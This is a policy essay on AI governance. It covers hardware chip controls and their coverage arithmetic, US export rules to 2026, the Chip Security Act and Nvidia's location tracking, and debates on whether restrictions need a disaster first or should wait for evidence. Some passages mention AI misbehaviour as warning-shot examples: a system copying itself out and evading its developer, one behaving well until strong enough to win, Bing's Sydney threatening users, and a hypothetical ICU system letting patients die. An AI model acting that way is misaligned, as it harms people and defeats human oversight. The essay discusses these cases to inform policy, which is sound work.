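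Even after manufacturers start shipping chips with the control, the older ones stay in use. Suppose that total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, that every new chip carries the control and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* years the total is *g*^*t* times what it was at the start, so the share without the control is

1/*g*^*t* = *g*^−*t*.

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had been growing about 2.3-fold a year. A year later it estimated that the total across all the major chip designers was growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

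| Years after new chips start to carry the control | Share without it at *g* = 2.3 | Share without it at *g* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% |

At these rates, the share of computing power without controls falls to a tenth after 2.8 or 1.9 years. Firmware would take another six months to develop, for an implementation lag of roughly two and a half to three and a half years. A new chip design would take another two to three years, for a lag of roughly four to six. Engineers would have had to begin a redesign between 2024 and early 2026 for the new chip to cover nine-tenths of the world's computing power by the start of 2030.

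Percentages understate the remaining gap, because the old chips keep all their computing power when new ones arrive. If a million of them each sustained 10^15 operations a second and worked together perfectly, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours. Companies that want to lead the field will buy the newest chips, so a control on new chips would soon cover their largest training runs. But if some fixed amount of computing power is enough to build a dangerous system, the old chips may suffice for as long as they work.

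A firmware update could close part of the gap by adding a control to chips that people already own. Honest owners might install it if their warranty or future chip purchases depended on it, but smugglers would not.

### American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States has regulated AI chips since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chips worldwide. The rule also controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

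The Diffusion Rule barely took effect. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 BIS formally opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above the older limits.

In November 2026 BIS moved in the other direction, issuing a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. The House of Representatives had passed a bill against this in January, but the Senate had not acted on it. The BIS rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that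 already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule (National Law Review, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100 chips. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would take about five months to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a company can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked sites.

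This rule is a counterexample to a strong version of the timing argument, since within days it applied to chips that were already installed. But it requires exporters to obtain records of how data centres check their customers, and officials then have to find out whether those records are true. A location check or usage report would give officials something to compare the records with.

Congress wants to add such a check. Maggie Eastland, writing in Business Standard, reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill:

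- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies such as ASML.

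As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on the compromise text. The House had approved its own version in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The last committee chairman whose consent was needed for the three measures agreed on 3 December. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Supporters therefore have good reason for optimism, though Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

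The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, required location verification within 180 days of enactment, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. If that deadline survives and the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would start around the end of June 2027, more than four and a half years after the export controls it would help enforce. It would apply only to chips sent abroad, so the coverage table describes how location verification would spread through the stock of chips outside the United States.

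### Nvidia's objections and its change of course

Nvidia resisted tracking for most of this period. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When lawmakers proposed putting trackers in the hardware, the company replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress for a full technical review first and warned that the Act could cost too much and still miss its goals.

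Nvidia was developing location software all the same. According to Wccftech, it first offered the software to customers as an option, and the software estimated a chip's location from its measurements and network delays. In 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

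This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, but Fleet Intelligence is a much weaker control than the location checks researchers propose. It covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement and has not explained how audits would confirm a location. Before the requirement, the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. The main weakness is that customers install the program themselves. It can help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a front company that plans to resell them to China could keep the software running until the day it ships them, and officials would notice that the reports had stopped only if someone was monitoring them.

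### Rivalry and smuggling as the motive

No AI accident prompted any of these measures. The executive branch acted because it feared that China would use American chips for military or economic advantage, and Congress acted because smugglers had undermined existing controls. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), reports in November 2026 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive turned the matter into a national scandal, which revived the bills. The Banking Committee's chairman opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was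 jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Since 2022 the United States has restricted chips, the most important input to frontier AI, at considerable cost to one of its most valuable companies, even though there has been no AI catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments will never restrict advanced AI before a disaster. The scandal did create an opportunity to pass the Chip Security Act, but Cotton had introduced the bill 18 months earlier, so a finished proposal was ready.

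However, these rules govern who gets chips, not what they build with them. An American company may buy as many chips as it can afford and train whatever it likes. The Diffusion Rule's provision on model weights came closest to regulating AI models themselves, but it covered only their export. Rivalry with China gives Congress a reason to track chips in Malaysia but not to limit American training runs, and many politicians think it is a reason to speed them up.

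The Chip Security Act comes late as a measure against smuggling, which has already happened on a large scale. It would be early as preparation for a possible AI catastrophe, although few of its supporters present it that way. If it passes, tracked chips and working landmarks might later serve an AI safety agreement that its supporters never had in mind.

A government can also drop a control when it loses interest in the control's original purpose. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. The H200 decision a few months later suggests his doubt was reasonable. IST argues that policymakers have still not decided what the controls are ultimately for, or how to measure their success.

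### Privacy, lost sales and foreign chips

Hospitals and banks that buy chips do not want a foreign government to see how they use them. Location checks largely avoid this problem, because the landmark measures only how long a signed message took and has no access to the data that the chip processes. Usage reports are harder to defend, because they could reveal when a company was training a new product. Licences are the hardest to defend. A chip that stops when an authority withholds a file has a kill switch, which the authority could use in a trade dispute as easily as in an emergency. Designers can reduce this danger by requiring several parties to approve a refusal, or by applying licences only to chips in very large clusters. But they can't remove it, because licences work only if someone can withhold them.

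This also casts doubt on the timing argument's assumption that an idle function costs little. A dormant kill switch costs almost nothing to run, but customers may refuse to buy a chip that contains one. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company worries that other foreign customers will lose trust in them.

Some sellers think checks might help them. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales for a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, called the new export rules "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening. But he said he would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval. Without tracked chips, buyers like his may have to wait a long time for a licence or get no chips at all.

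Chips from other countries are a more serious problem. If buyers distrust American chips, they may turn to Huawei, and China is working to expand its own production. Let *f* be the share of new computing power that comes from chips without the control. After *t* years the uncontrolled share of the total is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*g*^−*t*.

If *f* is 10 percent and *g* is 2.3, this is 17 percent after three years instead of 8, and never falls below 10 percent. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chips remain behind in quality and quantity, and the MATCH Act is meant to keep them there. This may be enough for an export control, which aims to stop American chips from reaching China. An agreement to limit AI everywhere would need the same functions in Chinese chips. That would require the consent of the Chinese government, which has mostly encountered American chip controls as a way of holding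 it back.

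## The claim that restrictions will come only after a disaster

People who say that AI restrictions will come only after a disaster usually mean limits on development itself, such as the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, and not export rules for chips. They often run three claims together:

- **Necessity:** no strong law will pass without a disaster.
- **Sufficiency:** a disaster will be enough to produce one.
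- **Timing:** the law will then take effect before a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. A pessimist, for example, might think that only a disaster could move Congress, and that even a disaster probably wouldn't. Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if sufficiency and timing both hold, and evidence for necessity supports neither.

### A Sputnik or a Chernobyl

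In an early version of the claim, the turning point was a technical achievement rather than a disaster. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) asked whether governments could ban work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They defined an "AGI Sputnik" as an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and to policymakers that useful human-level AI is coming fairly soon. They thought a ban was infeasible before that moment because ordinary AI was too useful, nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and early AGI began, and other countries would speed up their own work to take advantage. After it, they expected that some countries would find AGI too valuable to give up, and that the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. But if progress stalled after the Sputnik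 moment, they thought there might be time for treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a milder version of this claim in their survey. They wrote that regulation might need an AGI equivalent of Sputnik, and that human-level AI might then arrive before negotiators could finish a new arms control treaty. They also noted that legislation tends to lag behind technology, and that most academics at the time did not consider AGI a serious threat. They still supported regulation, because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes and governments had successfully regulated many other technologies internationally. One treaty proposal in their survey would allow restrictions without a Sputnik-like event. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and member states would then have to regulate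 or temporarily prohibit it.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is probably the closest thing to an AGI Sputnik. Investment surged and no treaty followed, much as Goertzel and Pitt expected. The Soviet Union's launch of the original Sputnik satellite in 1957 had a similar effect. By 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. A shock that shows what a technology can do may lead governments to want more of it. Goertzel and Pitt also thought that monitoring AGI development would be nearly impossible, which looks less convincing now that frontier training requires very large buildings full of chips.

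The claim that restrictions will come only after a disaster comes mainly from Stuart Russell's account of a chief executive who called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Gardels quotes a fuller account in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive did not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and he feared that without one, they would stay out until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Chernobyl is a natural comparison because governments agreed on two international conventions within months of it.

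This remark is second-hand, and Russell names the executive in neither account, so nobody can ask him what he meant. It is better evidence of how one executive thinks than of what legislators will do. A company leader also has an interest in believing that only a disaster can bring regulation, because it gives them an excuse to carry on in the meantime. Russell himself told NDTV that governments should look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each kind of harm.

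### Why legislators might wait

There are three main reasons to expect a legislature to hold back until people have died.

The costs of a rule fall now, on a few organised firms, while its benefits come later and go to people who don't know they will benefit. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion a year each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $100 a year each. The public would gain $30 billion a year and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile. But each company would gladly spend many millions to defeat it, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $100. However, Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that some established interest groups would profit from slowing AGI down, so not all lobbying opposes restrictions.

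It is also hard to prove that a law prevented a disaster, because its opponents can say that none was going to happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared government spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to wait until after a disaster to act.

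Finally, states fear falling behind. If one country limits AGI research, others may speed up to take the lead, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note. Russell says companies face the same pressure. In his account, a chief executive who refused to release the next system until his researchers knew how to control it would lose his job, and the company would lose its business. According to Russell, quoted by Gardels, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

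A disaster would weaken the first two of these obstacles, because there would be identifiable victims and opponents could no longer call the danger imaginary. It would do much less to reduce rivalry, and might increase it. If a hostile country's AI had just shut down a government's power grid, that government would probably want better AI of its own. These reasons therefore support the claim that a disaster is necessary for restrictions more than the claim that it is sufficient. They don't prove that it is necessary, though. They show only that early laws face strong resistance, which is weaker where a technology has few buyers or the rule mainly hurts a rival, as the chip controls do.

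### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

An event is sufficient to bring about restrictions only if people see it as a warning about AI and draw the right conclusion from it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has argued that they often won't, because people have to infer that an event was a warning shot. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so the AI system involved will tend to look incompetent, and its misbehaviour will look like a bug that engineers can fix. His example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, which threatened some users. People who feared AI saw an early sign of hostile behaviour, but many others found the threats funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Microsoft adjusted the system and the public got used to it.

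Branwen compares this with the near misses of the Cold War. Some people take them as proof that nuclear war nearly happened, and others as proof that the safeguards worked. Someone who says "I will worry when there is a warning shot" can therefore keep waiting no matter how many occur.

Saying in advance what would count is a partial remedy. Someone could commit now to supporting a pause if, for example, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and evaded its developer for a week. That commitment would not be circular, but people might still explain the event away, and those who had made no commitment could still call it a bug.

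Branwen's argument applies best to near misses, since few people would laugh at an event that killed thousands. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, extends the doubt to real disasters. She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this would minimise cost and suffering. News would come out one hospital at a time. One might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and some relatives would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some would turn the story into a debate about end-of-life care.

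Elmore thinks people recognize an event as a warning only if it fits a picture of the danger they already have. She had thought for years about how language works and whether a machine could learn it, so she saw ChatGPT as a warning and left her job over it. She concludes that campaigners have to persuade people before a disaster, just as they would if none were coming.

Some who agree with Elmore about the groundwork think she underrates the role of the disaster itself. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a focusing event, and they have found that such events can push a neglected subject onto the agenda. On this view, neither the groundwork nor the event is enough alone, and campaigners should keep some effort in reserve for the weeks when politicians are paying attention. This seems compatible with most of what Elmore says, but it conflicts with the hope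 that a disaster will be enough to persuade people.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) sets out these doubts more systematically. It argues that for a warning shot to work, the event must be likely to happen at all, come early enough, have an emotional impact, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and advocates must have a workable policy ready.

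Different disasters would fail to meet different conditions. A pandemic engineered with AI would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish where it came from, as with COVID-19, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid or water supply would be easier to connect with AI, but people may have grown used to such attacks, and the obvious remedy is AI that defends computers. Anthropic made this argument after hackers misused its Claude model in 2025, saying the abilities that help attackers also make the model crucial for defence. Armed robots at a protest would frighten people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI developers.

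How strongly people react to an attack also depends on more than its technical severity. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the American company Colonial Pipeline, which shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

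The list of eight conditions may make success look less likely than it is. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, an event would meet all eight about 17 percent of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since a sudden and surprising event will usually have an emotional impact too. There may be many events, and only one has to succeed. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also counts a response as successful only if it would help prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, so a disaster could lead to a strong law and still not count as a success.

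### Gain-of-function research as a practice run

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, gives good reason to doubt that a disaster would be enough to bring restrictions. His example is gain-of-function research, which alters microbes and can make them more dangerous or more transmissible. Soares thought that banning it after COVID-19 should have been far easier than restricting AI, whether or not a laboratory caused the pandemic. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, while only a few researchers wanted the work to continue and no large industry depended on it. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. By his account, campaigners against gain-of-function research had achieved "approximately nothing", and he argued that if governments could not manage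 this easier case, nobody should count on them to restrict AI.

Some readers replied that one case is weak evidence, because a government can be good at one task and bad at another that looks easier. In a discussion of Soares's post, one reader listed threats to which governments had responded strongly:

- the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001
- the Y2K bug, a date error that threatened computers at the start of 2000
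- the loose weapons of the former Soviet Union, which the United States helped to secure and destroy under the Nunn-Lugar programme

The first of these supports the claim that a disaster is enough to bring restrictions, while the other two count against the claim that one is needed, because officials acted before the harm came. Another reader answered that AI is a harder problem than any of them, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have. That would explain why Soares remained pessimistic, but critics may not share this view of AI.

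A more specific objection is that things are easy to ban when there is little demand for them. A reader of Soares's post attributed this finding, from memory, to the researcher Anders Sandberg, with chemical weapons, human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals as examples. The finding supports Soares's argument about AI, because many people want AI. But it also makes the failure to ban gain-of-function research more puzzling, and suggests that something specific to that dispute prevented a ban.

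The history of that dispute is more mixed than Soares suggests. In 2014 a series of laboratory scares involving anthrax, bird flu and smallpox led the US government to impose a moratorium on some of this research, according to Evans and Muldoon (2021). None of the scares caused an outbreak, so the government was responding to near misses. The moratorium applied to federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 the government replaced it with a required review of risks and benefits, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021).

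The politics changed again after Soares wrote. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump preparing a crackdown on virology research, and in May 2025 he ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. Soares can fairly reply that a funding suspension in one country, more than five years after the pandemic began, is nothing like a global ban. His evidence therefore counts more against the claim that a disaster brings restrictions quickly than against the claim that a disaster is enough to bring them. It also suggests that the size of the harm does not reliably predict the speed of the response, since a few laboratory scares brought a moratorium within months.

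### A danger to the politicians themselves

In August 2026, the computer scientist David Krueger disputed the claim that restrictions will come only after a disaster. He thinks that people who expect late rules are comparing AI with the wrong cases. He argues that politicians could wait for an industrial disaster before acting because the victims would be other people. In his view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, without any smaller disaster coming first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they would treat a possible war with a rival power. Krueger prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

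He also points out that the number of worried people has grown every year, and very quickly in 2026, and that widespread job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped human control. He thinks most people haven't been paying attention, and that public statements or small incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can change that without mass deaths.

One reader answered that Krueger expects too much of logic. The reader argued that most people's beliefs are partly emotional and change when something shocking happens to them, and that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. But the reader thought a vivid and technically sound book, film or video game about how AI could go wrong might have the same effect as a disaster.

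Krueger's argument also depends on politicians believing that AI threatens their own lives, which is the point in dispute. A senator who thinks the risk of extinction is one in ten thousand will weigh it against jobs, donors and China, like any other issue. Nuclear history is not clear evidence that leaders will show restraint, either. Most governments that understood early what an atomic bomb could do tried to build one first, and their leaders then lived for decades under a threat to their own lives that they had helped to create. Leaders who thought that somebody could control a superintelligence might race to build one in the same way.

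Still, Krueger shows that the usual examples do not prove that a disaster must come before restrictions. They involve dangers that politicians could survive, so they provide little evidence of how politicians would respond to a danger they believed they could not survive.

### Whether the law would arrive in time

Suppose a warning always leads to a law and nothing else does. Whether the law comes before a catastrophe then depends on how often warnings and catastrophes occur and how long the law takes. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

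Let warnings arrive at random at an average rate of *w* a year, and catastrophes at a rate of *k* a year. Let *T* be the number of years from the first warning until the law has an effect in practice, so that it covers the recognition, decision and implementation lags together. In any short period the chances of a warning and of a catastrophe are in the ratio *w* to *k*, so the chance that a warning comes first is *w*/(*w* + *k*). The chance that no catastrophe then happens during the next *T* years is *e*^(−*kT*). The chance that the law comes first is therefore

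*P* = *w*/(*w* + *k*) × *e*^(−*kT*).

If warnings come once a year on average, catastrophes come once every twenty years on average, and a law takes three years, the chance that a warning comes before a catastrophe is 0.95, and the chance that the law then arrives before a catastrophe is 0.86. The chance of both is about 0.82. Three years is slightly longer than the 31 months between the leak and the end of the solvent's use in the earlier example.

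A constant *k* may be too optimistic, because AI systems are becoming more capable. If *k* instead doubles every year from the moment of the warning, growing smoothly, then *kT* in the formula becomes

*k*(2^*T* − 1)/ln 2,

where *k* is now the rate at the time of the warning. For three years this is about 0.50. The second factor falls from 0.86 to 0.60, and *P* from 0.82 to 0.57.

| Years from warning to effect (*T*) | Chance the law comes first, constant *k* | Chance the law comes first, *k* doubling yearly |
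|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 89% |
| 3 | 82% | 57% |
| 6 | 71% | 1% |
| 10 | 58% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 35% | under 0.1% |

The longer delays are realistic. A commenter on Soares's post who works on reforming institutions said that activists normally expect significant legislation to take 6 to 10 years. A disaster would presumably shorten that, but a control that needed a new chip design would still take roughly 4 to 6 years to cover most of the world's computing power. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, told the United Nations that an AGI treaty and its enforcement system might take 10, 20 or more years.

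The lowest figures in the right-hand column are too extreme to take literally. After six years of doubling, *k* would be 3.2 a year, or a catastrophe about every four months, and there is no evidence for such a rate. But the column does show that speed matters more if the danger is growing. Cutting *T* from three years to one adds about 9 percentage points if *k* is constant and about 30 if it doubles. Advocates can cut *T* by drafting bills and testing chip functions before any warning arrives. The Sanders-Casar bill might therefore prove useful after a disaster even if Congress rejects it now.

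Several assumptions behind these numbers could be wrong. The calculation assumes that any warning is enough to produce a law, while Branwen and Elmore think most warnings will have no effect. If only one warning in ten led to a law, the rate of useful warnings would drop from 1 a year to 0.1, and *P* would fall from 0.82 to 0.57, given constant *k* and a three-year delay. The law might also be ineffective or bind only one country.

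A warning could also change *k*. Some readers of Soares's post thought its main value would be to make companies take safety more seriously, which might lower *k* long before any law passed. But a warning that impressed generals and investors could raise *k*.

The most doubtful assumption is that small disasters come from the same process as large ones. The formula treats the two as separate streams of events, but a law prompted by a small disaster helps only if it also prevents the large one, and legislators usually write laws against what has just gone wrong. In industry, small accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Personal injuries such as slips and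 falls have different causes from explosions.

AI may be similar. If the worst danger is a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, then a decade of hacked companies and misbehaving chatbots might produce good laws on hacking and chatbots but no protection from that system. But *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old expectation that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and progress may be gradual, so a system might well try something dangerous and fail in public before another succeeded. The chance of a law coming before a catastrophe depends heavily on which view is right. If warnings of the relevant kind were as rare as catastrophes, at 0.05 a year each, a law that took three years would have about a 43 percent chance of coming first, even with *k* constant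 and every such warning heeded.

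## The case for waiting for evidence

People who want governments to wait for evidence oppose strict rules based on forecasts alone. They expect such rules to target the wrong things, protect the largest companies and remain in force after they stop being useful. They may still support action before a disaster, since a government could act early on evidence such as laboratory tests, incident reports and small harms.

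### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a full version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people staying in control of it. They argue that businesses don't hand important decisions to a system until it has done well at less important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early, while the damage was small. They treat AI systems that deceive their makers as an engineering problem, which developers already test for.

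Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. More observation would do much less to settle whether there will be a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong aims is like the asteroid, because research can show whether the assumptions behind the fear hold for the systems people actually build.

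But astronomers could safely keep measuring because they knew the asteroid would not arrive for seven years. Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI catastrophe will happen, and conclusive evidence of the danger might not come until one does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that people attach to AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

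Supporters of waiting also worry that rules set categories too soon. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat a program that refuses claims the same as one that reads scanned forms. Licences could also concentrate the market. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be minor for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would make it impossible for a company with $20 million to operate. Many products would then depend on a few models and share their flaws. Computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Windows.

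In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hard it can be to limit a government's response to a new technology. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would grow similarly, because capable models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict those models too, and then perhaps research.

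Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Governments could fund better security for hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. Much of this would help even if AI turned out not to be dangerous. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little of it. Politicians get little credit for preparation of any kind, so resilience faces some of the same political obstacles as early restrictions.

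Their case also does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a reviewer notes on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work.

### Evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess their risks and be able to shut them down. It would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had projected that the cost of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If so, the cost condition would soon have exempted many of the models the bill was meant to cover.

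That month, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also said that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in American and European rules.

They wanted governments to prepare while waiting for evidence. They called for research on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They also wanted developers to be more open about their models, and a blueprint that matched possible events with policy responses. For example, a government might decide in advance what it would do if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagreed about whether that would happen could still agree on the response, which would shorten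 the decision lag if it did.

But Bommasani and colleagues did not say how much evidence would be enough. Transformer took the wider calls for evidence-based policy to imply that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until more was known. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group made more specific recommendations. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they wanted policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus and to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. That requirement would itself be a binding rule adopted before the evidence is in.

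### Leaving harms to the courts

Existing law covers many of the harms AI can cause. People injured by a product can sue, and prosecutors can charge anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Nobody has to predict the harm first, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

Steven Shavell (1984) argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, but work badly when the company responsible can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape being sued. AI companies probably do understand their risks better than regulators. Even so, courts are better suited to a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous advice than to a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company. Computer attacks fall somewhere in between, because the victims may never find out whose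 system was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability is better suited to AI than rules made in advance, but they also see important limits, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm.

### The Trump administration's position

President Trump also opposes strict rules, but mainly because of competition with China. In an interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He thinks the Justice Department can manage the risk (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that he would not let anyone stifle it (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

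For now the Trump administration relies largely on AI companies to police themselves. In September Trump and the leaders of several of these companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Trump's position differs from evidence-based policy because he has not said what evidence would change his mind. Two weeks before the accord, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). According to Lautier, Trump also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed, Congress will have fewer state experiments to learn from.

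Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the argument from rivalry. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and he asks why a country should give up lasting safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. Supporters of the administration could answer that a country with a small lead should not slow down at all. Abiri's figures show that the lead is fragile, but not how a country should respond.

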